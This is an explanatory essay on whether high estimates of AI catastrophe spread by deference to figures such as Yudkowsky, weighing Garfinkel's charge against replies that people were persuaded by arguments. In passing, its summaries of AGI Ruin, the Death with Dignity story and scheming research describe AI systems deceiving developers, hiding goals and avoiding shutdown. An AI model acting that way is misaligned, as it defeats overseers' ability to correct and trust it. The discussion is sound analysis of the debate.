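# Do high estimates of AI catastrophe spread by deference? The charge, the replies and the evidence

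## Who holds high estimates and what it means to defer

p(doom) is shorthand for the probability that a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term grew up on the web forum LessWrong and reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Among people who work on making AI safe, the figures run from a few per cent to near certainty, and there is a long-running argument about how the highest ones spread. Some critics, many of them worried about AI themselves, think people picked up these numbers by trusting a few founding thinkers, above all the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, without checking the arguments. Others reply that the arguments did the persuading. Both positions depend on what the numbers measure, who gives them and what counts as deferring.

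### What a p(doom) figure measures

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so every estimate of the probability is a guess. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, makes this point but allows that expert guesses may be the best evidence available. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist whose own estimate is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

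People also use P(doom) to refer to different events. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Axios notes that other people include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want, published separate estimates for several outcomes. He gave 22% to an AI takeover and 11% to most humans dying because of one. He also gave 20% to most humans dying, from a takeover or otherwise, within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. A journalist could truthfully report his P(doom) as 11% or 46%, depending on which outcome counted as doom.

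Deadlines cause a quieter kind of confusion. Hinton's 10–20% is for extinction within three decades, according to Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within one decade at over 10%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. The two figures sound alike. But a 10% risk per decade, held constant for thirty years, comes to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is above the top of Hinton's range. (The constant rate is only for illustration. Many people who worry about AI expect the risk to bunch around the arrival of systems much smarter than humans.)

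Estimates also depend on the conditions attached to them. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, assuming people make a realistic effort to prevent it, and said his figure would be more like 50% with no such effort. In a September 2026 statement quoted by Axios, he said he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, without more robust alignment. Suppose somebody gives a 95% chance of catastrophe if a company builds superintelligence with present methods, and a 40% chance that some company will do so. Her overall figure from that route is 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%, and a reader may see either 95% or 38% quoted as her estimate. For these same reasons, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* cautions readers about directly comparing the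 estimates in its chart.

### How near-certain doom became a public position

Modern alignment research grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. About 25 years ago he founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how the arrival of smarter-than-human AI could go well. Many prominent researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with their decision to join the field, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. He also started LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason with fewer biases. Many alignment researchers still publish there first. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, helped bring concern about AI catastrophe into academia. In a 2003 paper he popularised the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI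 that turns the world into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal. Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good, started small, with causes such as malaria nets. Its donors now dominate the funding of AI safety outside companies.

Around 1999 Yudkowsky hoped superintelligence would arrive soon, partly as protection against nanotechnology, and several of his forecasts from those years failed. He later disavowed his work from before 2003 and came to see an AI with the wrong goals as the main danger. By the early 2010s, as he recalls, he put the chance of doom at around 50%. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the best-known statement of the charge that high estimates spread by deference, reports this figure and names Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing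 and popularising the worry about AI catastrophe.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took the case to a much wider readership. Garfinkel describes it as a somewhat fleshed-out and adjusted version of Yudkowsky's arguments. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both relied on a fast "takeoff", in which an AI improves so suddenly that the first project to build one gains an advantage nobody else can undo. If that system has the wrong goals, people get no second chance to correct it. One of Bostrom's chapters asks whether the default outcome is doom.

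Public estimates already differed widely at that time. A 2014 press article paraphrased Nate Soares, who would soon run MIRI, as giving humanity a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. In 2017 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers advice group, estimated the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. One commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalled objecting that this understated specialists' views, since more than 80% of them put the risk above 10%. He based this on private correspondence, so outsiders cannot check it, but it suggests that gloomier views were circulating before they were widely published.

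The position became highly visible in 2022. On 1 April Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises it as three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and no one has a strategy that could plausibly work; people should still maximise the log odds of survival; and they should do so by thinking of themselves as helping humanity to "die with dignity". Odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and on a logarithmic scale each doubling of the odds counts equally. Moving from a 1% chance to a 2% chance is therefore worth about as much as moving from 50% to 67%, which gives a person who expects to fail a reason to keep working. Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, some readers were unsure whether he meant it, but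 colleagues at MIRI confirmed, with his approval, that his pessimism was sincere, although the title was a joke.

Yudkowsky (2022) gave the detailed argument two months later, on 5 June, in *AGI ruin*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. He sets a low bar for success, saying he would accept an AGI that carries out some decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He takes as already established both orthogonality, the claim that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

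From there *AGI Ruin* runs roughly as follows:

- AI will not level off at human ability. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, passed everything humans knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself.
- A system far above human ability could overpower people even if it began with nothing more than an internet connection.
- Developers cannot simply agree to abstain, because suitable chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five others can as well.
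- Somebody would therefore have to use a powerful AGI to stop the rest, and a system strong enough to do that is strong enough to kill everyone.
- Developers can train a system only where its mistakes are survivable, yet its good behaviour has to carry over to situations where they are not. Some faults, such as deceiving the developers, may not appear until the system is capable enough to profit from them.

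Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to get all this right on the "first critical try". He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. An educated outsider can assess some of these steps, such as the one about rival developers. But whether behaviour learned in training carries over to far more dangerous settings is a technical question, and probably the one on which readers are most tempted to take somebody's word.

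In early 2024 MIRI shifted its strategy to communicating its view of the danger (MIRI 2025). In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die, and they ask governments to stop such attempts by international agreement. A year later the subject reached a mass audience when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew over 110 million views on X, and Hubinger publicly backed him.

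### The range in 2026

The table lists figures that people worried about AI have stated, with the event and deadline where the speaker gave them.

| Person | Figure | Event and deadline | When stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom", no deadline | quoted September 2026 | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | virtually 100% | misaligned AI kills everyone | 2022 | Garfinkel |
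| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% | "doom", no deadline | 2023 | the book's website |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, formerly OpenAI | 70% | "doom", no deadline | 2023 | the book's website |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 50% | AI wipes humans out, undefined period | 2024 | the book's website |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | 2025 | Axios |
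| Elon Musk | up to 20% | extinction, no deadline | quoted September 2026 | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | extinction within three decades | by October 2025 | Snoswell and colleagues |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | extinction within a decade | September 2026 | Axios |

The three middle entries come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares have an interest in showing that others are alarmed. The entries are also two or three years old, and people's estimates change. Hendrycks said when he gave his figure that it had been lower in the past. Even current reports differ, with two Axios articles from the same day giving Amodei's estimate as 25% and as 10–25%.

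From here on, a "pessimist" is someone who thinks AI catastrophe is more likely than not, and a "moderate" is someone who takes it seriously but gives it a clearly lower probability. By the figures in the table, Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and Kokotajlo are pessimists, Mostaque is borderline, and Amodei, Musk and Hinton are moderates. Hubinger gave only a lower bound, so his statement does not show which group he belongs to. The table leaves out people like Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

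### Deferring, and being persuaded

To defer is to hold a belief because someone else holds it, without having checked that person's reasons. For example, a new researcher reads the main arguments and estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe. A colleague tells her his estimate is 70%. She has not heard his reasons, but she thinks he is as likely to be right as she is, so she averages the two estimates and tells people 40%. Her *independent impression*, what she would believe based only on her own assessment of the arguments, is still 10%. Her *all-things-considered view*, what she believes after giving weight to other people's opinions, is 40%.

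If the colleague had explained his reasons, and she had examined them and been moved to 40%, her independent impression would be 40%. She would have been persuaded, and someone who heard only her number could not tell this from deference. Mixed cases are probably common. She might follow most of his argument but take his word for one technical step, deferring on a premise and reasoning her own way to the conclusion.

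Confusing the two kinds of figure leads to *double counting*, which means treating several opinions as separate evidence when they come partly from one source. A third person who hears 70% from the colleague and 40% from her, and averages them, gets 55%. The average of the two independent impressions, 70% and 10%, is 40%. The extra fifteen points arise because her 40% already includes the colleague's view.

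Deference can also lower an estimate. Hinton said in 2024 that he thinks the risk is more than 50%, but that he does not say so because other people think it is lower. That is his independent impression. His widely quoted 10–20% is his all-things-considered view, which takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows. Christiano said of his 2023 figures that he would not recommend deferring to the 15%, the only one related to his day job, and still less to any of the others.

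### What the charge claims

The charge that high estimates spread by deference combines three claims: people defer, deferring raises their estimates, and those estimates are therefore unjustified. Someone can accept the first claim without the second, or the first two without the third.

Few people dispute that deference happens, and saying so is not in itself a criticism. Garfinkel calls deferring reasonable, especially for someone who does not yet know much about AI. How much people defer remains an open question, and answering it requires evidence about how particular people came to their views.

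Deference can raise or lower people's estimates, depending on whom they listen to. Someone who gives Yudkowsky's opinion a lot of weight will usually move up, while someone who gives weight to the whole field may move down, as Hinton did. The best test would compare people's independent impressions with the estimates they report. Garfinkel did not have such data, but he had the impression, backed by some worrying anecdotes, that excessive deference to a few highly visible thinkers may be making newcomers more frightened than they need to be.

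Showing that people copied their estimates is not enough to show that the estimates are unjustified. If the colleague in the example knows far more about AI than the new researcher does, the 40% is better supported than the 10%. So a critic also has to argue either that the trusted person is less reliable than followers suppose, or that followers are counting one opinion several times. Garfinkel argues mainly about reliability: people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. He also says that the risk deserves extremely serious attention, and that he is mostly leaving the arguments for it aside. That limits what he can conclude, because showing that someone took 90% on trust does not show that 90% is too high.

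## The case that a few people's authority drives the high estimates

In June 2022, two weeks after Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that the authority of a few people was probably frightening others more than it should. Garfinkel himself put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century, one that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, at a low to mid single-digit percentage. He said that his view was volatile and that even this figure was extremely high. Most of the post examines Yudkowsky's record, including two early predictions that failed and later claims that Garfinkel considered significantly overconfident, though nobody yet knew whether they were wrong. Only a few paragraphs discuss how estimates spread, but Garfinkel defended that part of his argument at more length in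 a comment after the discussion.

### How a newcomer's estimate could rise

Garfinkel thinks it sensible for people new to AI risk to defer to others, because working through the arguments takes a long time. If he had ten hours to form a view about some application of nanotechnology, he writes, he would want to know what people who had already studied it believed, and learning the chemistry and engineering would be a poor use of the time. Yudkowsky is one of the most obvious people for a newcomer to AI risk to defer to. He has probably spent longer on the arguments than anyone else, and some people respect him more than any other public intellectual. Garfinkel had come across the idea that Yudkowsky is virtually the only person who can think clearly about alignment. Garfinkel also suspects that people's beliefs drift towards those of someone they respect without their noticing, even if they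 never decided to defer.

Newcomers also know less about how much specialists disagree. Someone who has heard Yudkowsky's view that catastrophe is nearly certain, but not Christiano's 22% estimate for an AI takeover, may take near-certainty for the expert view and not realize they could choose between the two.

The influence can also be indirect, through what Garfinkel calls deference cascades. Suppose a student adopts her mentor's estimate of 60%, which the mentor reached partly by giving weight to Yudkowsky's views. The student may never have read Yudkowsky and could truthfully say that she doesn't defer to him. Asking people whom they trust will therefore miss some of this influence. This also makes Garfinkel's claim hard to refute, because an estimate with no visible link to Yudkowsky might still be partly based on his views.

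Commenters on Garfinkel's post disagreed about whether Nate Soares's estimate was independent of Yudkowsky's. One pointed out that Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, came to AI safety much later than Yudkowsky, seemed no less able, and gave roughly the same probability of doom. Another replied that this wasn't much independent evidence, since somebody who disagreed would be unlikely to become MIRI's director. The first answered that the point was Soares's talent and years of research, and had little to do with his job. Both could be right. Soares may have reasoned carefully to his conclusion, and MIRI may also have been an organisation that only someone with that conclusion would end up running. An outsider can't easily tell whether the two matching estimates are independent.

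Garfinkel's evidence that people defer in this way consists of his impressions, some anecdotes, and the observation that people sometimes cite Yudkowsky's reputation as a reason for their views. Two readers add a little testimony in the thread. One, who was relatively new to effective altruism, had wondered why so few people pushed back against confident predictions of doom within ten years, and had attributed this to reverence for Yudkowsky. But this reader already doubted the predictions, so the comment describes how the community looked to a newcomer and doesn't show a newcomer deferring. The other, who doesn't work on AI risk, said they had always relied heavily on deference and found the post helpful.

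The concessions of Garfinkel's opponents are better evidence, because they had no obvious reason to concede the point unless they believed it. A commenter who works at MIRI, speaking personally, agreed that deference to Yudkowsky significantly influences a lot of people's views, both directly and indirectly. One of the post's sharpest critics, who downvoted it and called its main conclusion transparently false, also thought that a bunch of people were giving Yudkowsky's views too much weight. But both were reporting impressions, and neither said how far anyone's estimate had moved.

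Another commenter thought that many trusting people had raised their estimates a lot after *AGI Ruin* and "Death with Dignity", that others had then copied them, and that Garfinkel was trying to repair the damage by pushing estimates back down. In the commenter's view, the deeper problem was that people averaged one another's conclusions, weighting them by seniority, karma (the score that readers' votes give a forum post) and general vibes, when they should have been finding out which steps in the reasoning they disagreed about. If that is right, persuading people to trust Yudkowsky less would change their estimates without stopping them from deferring, and they would depend on authority just as much if they copied Garfinkel's estimate of a few per cent.

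### What excess fear would cost

Garfinkel wrote because he thought mistaken pessimism does practical damage. He worried that it would lead people to neglect other dangers, including other existential risks from AI, and make members of the community anxious and alienated. It could also make them look irrational, cultish or even threatening, and put off people who might have worked on important problems. After the discussion he added a less likely harm, that someone convinced of doom might take drastic and dangerous action.

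All of these harms depend on the estimates being too high. The commenter from MIRI accepted that widespread belief in imminent death would do serious harm if it were mistaken, but didn't think it was. They also thought the benefits of discussing it openly strongly outweighed the harms.

A commenter's example shows how much the number can matter when funders divide money between causes. Work to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity achieves far less if AI is going to kill everyone anyway, so its value is roughly proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of doom from AI. The commenter used 99.99% as Yudkowsky's estimate, which makes the pandemic work worth one ten-thousandth of what it would be if *p* were zero. That figure was second-hand, and another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's considered view was nearer 95%. At 95% the work keeps a twentieth of its value. At 5%,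 close to Garfinkel's own range, it keeps nineteen-twentieths. A funder who moved from 5% to 95% would value the pandemic work one-nineteenth as much as before.

Accepting Yudkowsky's view of the danger doesn't by itself mean that the money should go to AI safety. Another commenter objected that anyone who adopts that view should also consider his view of the remedies, and he seems to think extra funding would do very little. A funder who copied only his probability could end up with a plan that neither Yudkowsky nor Garfinkel would endorse. This may be a more realistic worry than people adopting all of Yudkowsky's views, because a single number is much easier to pass on than the reasoning behind it.

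There is also some evidence for the damage to reputation. One participant in the thread had heard several machine learning researchers dismiss the subject with remarks like "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". So his prominence may have raised estimates among people who joined the community while lowering them among people who stayed away. A study of the community alone would miss the second effect.

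### The reaction to "Death with Dignity"

Garfinkel's main evidence is the big reaction to Yudkowsky's announcement of 1 April 2022. Garfinkel wrote that the post contained no significant new arguments, and that he couldn't imagine a similar post by somebody else having nearly as large an impact. He concluded that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people beyond the effect of his arguments. He decided to publish his criticisms because he thought Yudkowsky's view was wrong and damaging.

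One LessWrong reader said that the announcement had brought them to tears, and asked how to cope psychologically with the idea that humanity is doomed.

Garfinkel's description of the post is fair, though incomplete. Yudkowsky says at the top that survival is unattainable, and supports this with a short story about a company whose researchers notice signs that a system may be planning to deceive them. The managers have no remedy, can't be sure the signs mean anything, and carry on because competitors are close behind. A reader who didn't already accept that alignment is extremely hard would find little there to change her mind.

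But most of the post consists of questions and answers on how to behave if the situation is as bad as Yudkowsky thinks. He tells readers not to lie to keep others calm. He also warns them not to bet everything on an unlikely assumption just because the alternative is too painful to think about, since people who do this once tend to do it again and soon lose touch with reality. He argues that anyone who thinks the consequences justify robbing a bank for charity has not thought through the consequences. One commenter on Garfinkel's post said that this material was the point of the announcement, and that Yudkowsky had been saying similar things about the probability of doom since the previous September.

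The same commenter objected that it was wrong to suggest that everyone took the post seriously "based on deference alone", because Yudkowsky had already written hundreds of thousands of words on why alignment is hard. Many of those words are in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, transcribed discussions between Yudkowsky and other researchers, several of whom disagreed with him. The series was complete a month before the announcement, and Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah had invited readers to put follow-up questions to them on 2 March. The discussion page has 199 comments, so some people had clearly been following the series.

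One of Garfinkel's defenders asked what share of the people who agreed with Yudkowsky had read the conversations, which are very long, poorly organised and lack summaries. *AGI Ruin* was easier to read, but it came out two months after the announcement. Another defender said that "deference alone" was a stronger claim than the one worth worrying about. People might read the arguments on both sides and then trust Yudkowsky's judgement of how they balance out, because of his status, his confidence, his emotive style, or his references to complicated models in his head that he often doesn't explain. Someone like this could truthfully say that she had read the arguments, but her probability would still come partly from Yudkowsky's.

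This second answer is better. Almost everyone with an opinion about AI risk has heard some of the arguments, so few people could be deferring in the pure sense. Weighing arguments is also the hardest part to do alone. A reader can understand why a system might hide its intentions during training without having much idea whether that makes catastrophe 10% or 90% likely.

A remark by a commenter sympathetic to Yudkowsky also supports Garfinkel's case. The commenter was somewhat surprised that the announcement had changed anyone's beliefs, since gloom was Yudkowsky's usual message. People who had followed him closely learned little from the announcement, so if estimates did rise, they probably rose most among people who hadn't. Those people had read fewer of his arguments, and what they learned was that he thought humanity was doomed.

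There are other possible explanations for the reaction, however. Readers who already put the risk at 50% may have been upset without changing their estimate. Arguments that Garfinkel already knew may have been new to some readers, who could have followed the announcement back to the longer work and found it convincing. Readers may also have been responding to Yudkowsky's report that MIRI had failed to solve alignment, which he was in a position to know. Anyone who had been counting on MIRI to succeed had good reason to become more pessimistic, whatever they thought of his forecasting.

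Garfinkel's comparison with an unknown author doesn't isolate deference either, because a famous author would attract a bigger response even if every reader judged the content independently. One commenter said they probably wouldn't have read *AGI Ruin* if a random person on the internet had posted it, but that they read it carefully and thought about it, mostly because of Yudkowsky's track record and writing ability. This reader paid attention because of his authority, but it may not have influenced what they concluded.

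So the episode makes it likely that Yudkowsky's stated belief affected some people, at least in how frightened they felt. It can't show how many changed their estimates, or by how much, because Garfinkel had no record of what readers believed on 31 March. It also can't show that the new estimates were too high. Garfinkel bases that claim on his own view of the arguments and on Yudkowsky's record.

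### Sempere's doubts about 80%

In January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, in which he tried to explain why estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 made him uneasy. He still thought the risk was important, but he believed something must be going wrong when people treat catastrophe as almost certain, and deference is only one possible explanation.

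First, Sempere suspects that the arguments people hear are a skewed sample of the arguments that exist. People who fear AI have a strong motive to spend years working out how it could kill everyone, while hardly anybody has a comparable motive to work out why it won't. A newcomer could therefore read everything available, judge each argument fairly, defer to nobody, and still arrive at too high a number. Showing that someone read the arguments and found them persuasive would answer Garfinkel's charge, at least in that person's case, but not Sempere's.

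He also points to problems in how the community forms its beliefs, and to the long chains of reasoning behind high estimates, whose key concepts are imprecise. Even if each step in a chain looks strong, someone who is 90% sure of each of six independent steps should be only about 53% sure of all six, since 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. (The numbers are an illustration and aren't Sempere's.) Imprecise concepts make this worse, because a word like "AGI" or "goal" can change meaning between steps without the reasoner noticing.

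Pessimists reply that there are many routes to disaster and that survival requires a long list of things to go right, so the same arithmetic counts against the optimist. Someone who doubts a chain of reasoning should move back towards what she believed before she heard it. The dispute therefore depends on whether catastrophe or survival is the sensible starting assumption for machines much smarter than people. Sempere's unease is a reason to avoid extreme estimates in either direction, but by itself it doesn't establish which extreme is more mistaken.

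He acknowledged that putting a feeling into words can produce rationalisations for it, and that the essay mixes controversial points with obvious ones. He also acknowledged that it responds to his own imperfectly digested version of a worldview he had met in rationalist circles between about 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody holds any more.

A comment on the essay raises the further problem that people who put the risk near 5% may already have allowed for Sempere's doubts. Suppose someone finds the arguments convincing enough to say 30%, then lowers her figure to 5% because she knows that worried people produced most of them. If she lowers it again after reading Sempere, she has counted the same consideration twice. His doubts apply most strongly to people who report 80% straight from the arguments, and give much less reason to revise a moderate's estimate. An outsider can't use them to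 tell whether an estimate has already been discounted.

### Insularity

A related complaint is about the structure of the field rather than any particular leader. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Transformer describes a small world in which the same people fund, employ, befriend and date one another. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. A close-knit group of like-minded donors supports many of the programmes that train new researchers. The article warns that when funders and researchers live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, people may mistake groupthink for truth.

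There is also little outside scrutiny. Many researchers publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where authors must gain "significant trust" from existing members before they can join, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

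These conditions could push estimates up. People who find the danger vivid are likelier to join the field, and some become senior enough to choose projects, award grants and teach newcomers. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who saw a risk of such bias in studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. They compared that work with the ape language research of fifty years ago, whose practitioners wanted to believe that their animals could talk. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers that report scheming, and that concerned researchers may be prone to read "rogue" behaviour into ambiguous results. The team took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted more rigorous evidence for it.

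The insularity critics worry that the evidence is biased before anyone forms a probability, whereas Garfinkel worries that a newcomer adopts somebody else's probability. If the critics are right, a newcomer who carefully checks the published experiments could still be misled, even in a community with no famous figures.

Insularity may not always raise estimates. Dan Hendrycks, one of the critics in Transformer's article, has given a probability of doom above 80%, even though he accepts that a few influential people steer the field. He calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does by studying its internal workings, "misguided", and attributes it to the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Pressure inside the companies may lower estimates instead. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for making claims about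 how good AI will be was much lower than for talking about its downsides.

Pessimism may also cause the insularity. Researchers who expect human-level AI within a couple of years have little patience for peer review, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared three months at the frontier to three years elsewhere. If people withdraw from academia because they are already alarmed, then alarm in an isolated community doesn't show that isolation produced it.

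### The accusation of a cult

The harshest version of the charge comes mostly from people who reject the whole concern. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which claims that worry about AI risk has become a cult. He compared it to past apocalyptic sects and said its members sound extreme because they have worked themselves into a frenzy, not because they know something secret. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in people dismissing the danger, although this has no bearing on whether he is right.

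Milder versions of the suspicion come from people with no such interest. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to see people worried about existential risk much as they would see someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Garfinkel feared that high estimates would make the community seem cultish to outsiders, though he thought AI might plausibly deserve more attention than any other existential risk.

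Andreessen's charge goes much further than Garfinkel's. Garfinkel describes a reasonable habit, relying on people who know more, which goes wrong when somebody relies too heavily on one person. He can believe this and still think the arguments for worry are partly good. On Andreessen's account the arguments hardly matter, because belonging to the group explains the belief. That is a weak reason for outsiders not to read them. Many sects have wrongly predicted the end of the world, but that doesn't make every prediction of catastrophe wrong, and a group with unhealthy habits can still notice a real danger.

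The cult account also doesn't fit some of the facts well. Members of the community publicly disagree about how likely catastrophe is, with estimates from a few per cent to near certainty. Garfinkel criticised the community's most famous thinker on the EA Forum. One commenter was a bit confused that the forum's rules allowed the post, but others replied that prohibiting it would do more harm. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent his career in universities and at Google, puts the risk above 50% before deferring to less worried colleagues. His estimate is hard for Andreessen to explain, because Andreessen attributes extreme views to group membership. It doesn't count against Garfinkel's argument, because he never claimed that everybody with a high estimate had borrowed it.

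## The reply that people were persuaded by arguments

The obvious reply to Garfinkel is that people worry about AI because they looked at the arguments and found them convincing. Yudkowsky and Bostrom set out their reasoning at book length, and others have attacked and defended it in public for well over a decade, so nobody has to take it on trust. Many people who accept the arguments can say which steps they find strong, which they doubt, and why, which would be hard for someone who had only adopted someone else's estimate.

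### Reasoning in public

In AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence*, for example, the researcher Jacob Hilton assesses the case for worry claim by claim. He saw a trend of AI systems misgeneralising, or wrongly applying what they learned in training to new situations, at increasingly high levels of abstraction. He thought the failures so far were easy to explain and that more training data would probably help, though perhaps not enough for future models. He knew of no empirical evidence that existing models sought power. It seems unlikely that he reached this mixture of verdicts by copying someone else's p(doom).

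There is a longer example in the dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* between Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, and a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger thought Yudkowsky and Soares were far too confident. He put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, which he still considered insanely high. He listed five ways in which things could turn out well, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

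- People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- Researchers solve alignment with better methods (70%).
- An AI alarms people with a near miss, and they shut it down (60%).
- The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

Harms answers him stage by stage. By the third stage the blogger has already assumed that ordinary training failed, yet one of his reasons for optimism there is that developers can shape an AI's drives with reinforcement learning. Since reinforcement learning is a large part of ordinary training, the blogger has counted the same reason for hope twice. The fourth stage requires the AI to do something frightening, and then people to notice, band together, win, and more or less permanently ban a technology that already exists. Harms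 thinks 60% is far too high for that. He also points out that anyone can make catastrophe look likely by the same method. For example, if humanity has a 99% chance of getting through each of the next hundred years, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through them all.

They also disagree about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The blogger expects this to produce an AI that people like. Harms replies that it teaches a model to please its raters, so a model trained by slaveholders would learn to argue for slavery. A pseudonymous reader, 1a3orn, pointed out that the blogger was probably using the term loosely to mean present methods in general, and Harms added a note admitting that much of his section might not address what the blogger meant. The blogger had also corrected some mistakes in his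 review.

Neither of them could have carried on this argument by citing Yudkowsky's reputation. Harms relies on other people's opinions once, when he objects that the blogger is more optimistic than the average expert and than several people he respects, but most of his essay doesn't depend on that objection.

The exchange also shows how much the arguments leave to the reader's judgement. A reader who accepts the blogger's first and last figures but halves the three in the middle gets about a 21% chance of catastrophe. If she gives those three hopes no chance, she gets 72%.

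Even Harms thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is making an error, because one book on a controversial subject shouldn't make anyone extremely confident. He explains that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are so pessimistic because they have spent many years looking for solutions and found none. Readers can't check that experience the way they can check an argument, so they have to decide how far to believe the people who report it. Someone who has read only the book and puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% may therefore simply have found it persuasive, while someone who puts it at 99% is probably also relying on some trust in its authors.

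In an interview that Harms quotes, Yudkowsky said that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, and couldn't work out who was right. He was warning against relying on AI systems to solve alignment, since people would find it even harder to check the work of a machine that might be lying. But if he is right about the ten years, people still had to choose whom to believe even though the arguments were public.

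### When the origin of a belief matters

Showing where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false. A child who believes the Earth goes round the Sun because her teacher said so is right, even if the teacher was guessing. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of its source. If every pessimist had copied Yudkowsky, they could still be right about the danger from AI.

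The origin of a belief does matter when the believer would have held it whether or not it was true. If a thermometer is stuck at 20°C, the room may well be at 20°C, but the reading is no reason to think so. Suppose a man puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and a friend tells him she is convinced that it is coming. If she would have been convinced whether or not the danger was real, because everyone she admires is, he should stay at 30%. If she checks arguments well enough that she would be twice as likely to end up convinced in a world where the danger is real as in one where it is not, his odds should double from 3:7 to 6:7, or about 46%.

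A copied belief can still have value on this test. If the friend copied someone whose view would have been different had the facts been different, hers would have been too.

Having read the arguments is not enough to clear someone of the charge of deference. Sempere worried that newcomers meet a skewed sample of them, and a reader who finds every one convincing might have been just as convinced by a bad argument. Having rejected some popular arguments for doom, or changed her estimate in a direction her friends disliked, counts in her favour.

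In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, one of Garfinkel's sharpest critics thought that effective altruists' strong movement towards Yudkowsky's views over a decade was much more compelling evidence about him than the failed predictions Garfinkel had collected. The movement is good evidence if people examined his reasons and were persuaded, but if they moved because they trusted him, their agreement mostly repeats his own opinion. It can't settle the dispute until we know what caused it.

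Optimists can be biased too, since a researcher who has devoted her career to AI has a motive to think it will go well, whether or not it will. So the test is most useful for people who changed their minds against their own interests and outside the circles where Yudkowsky's reputation was high.

### Two late converts

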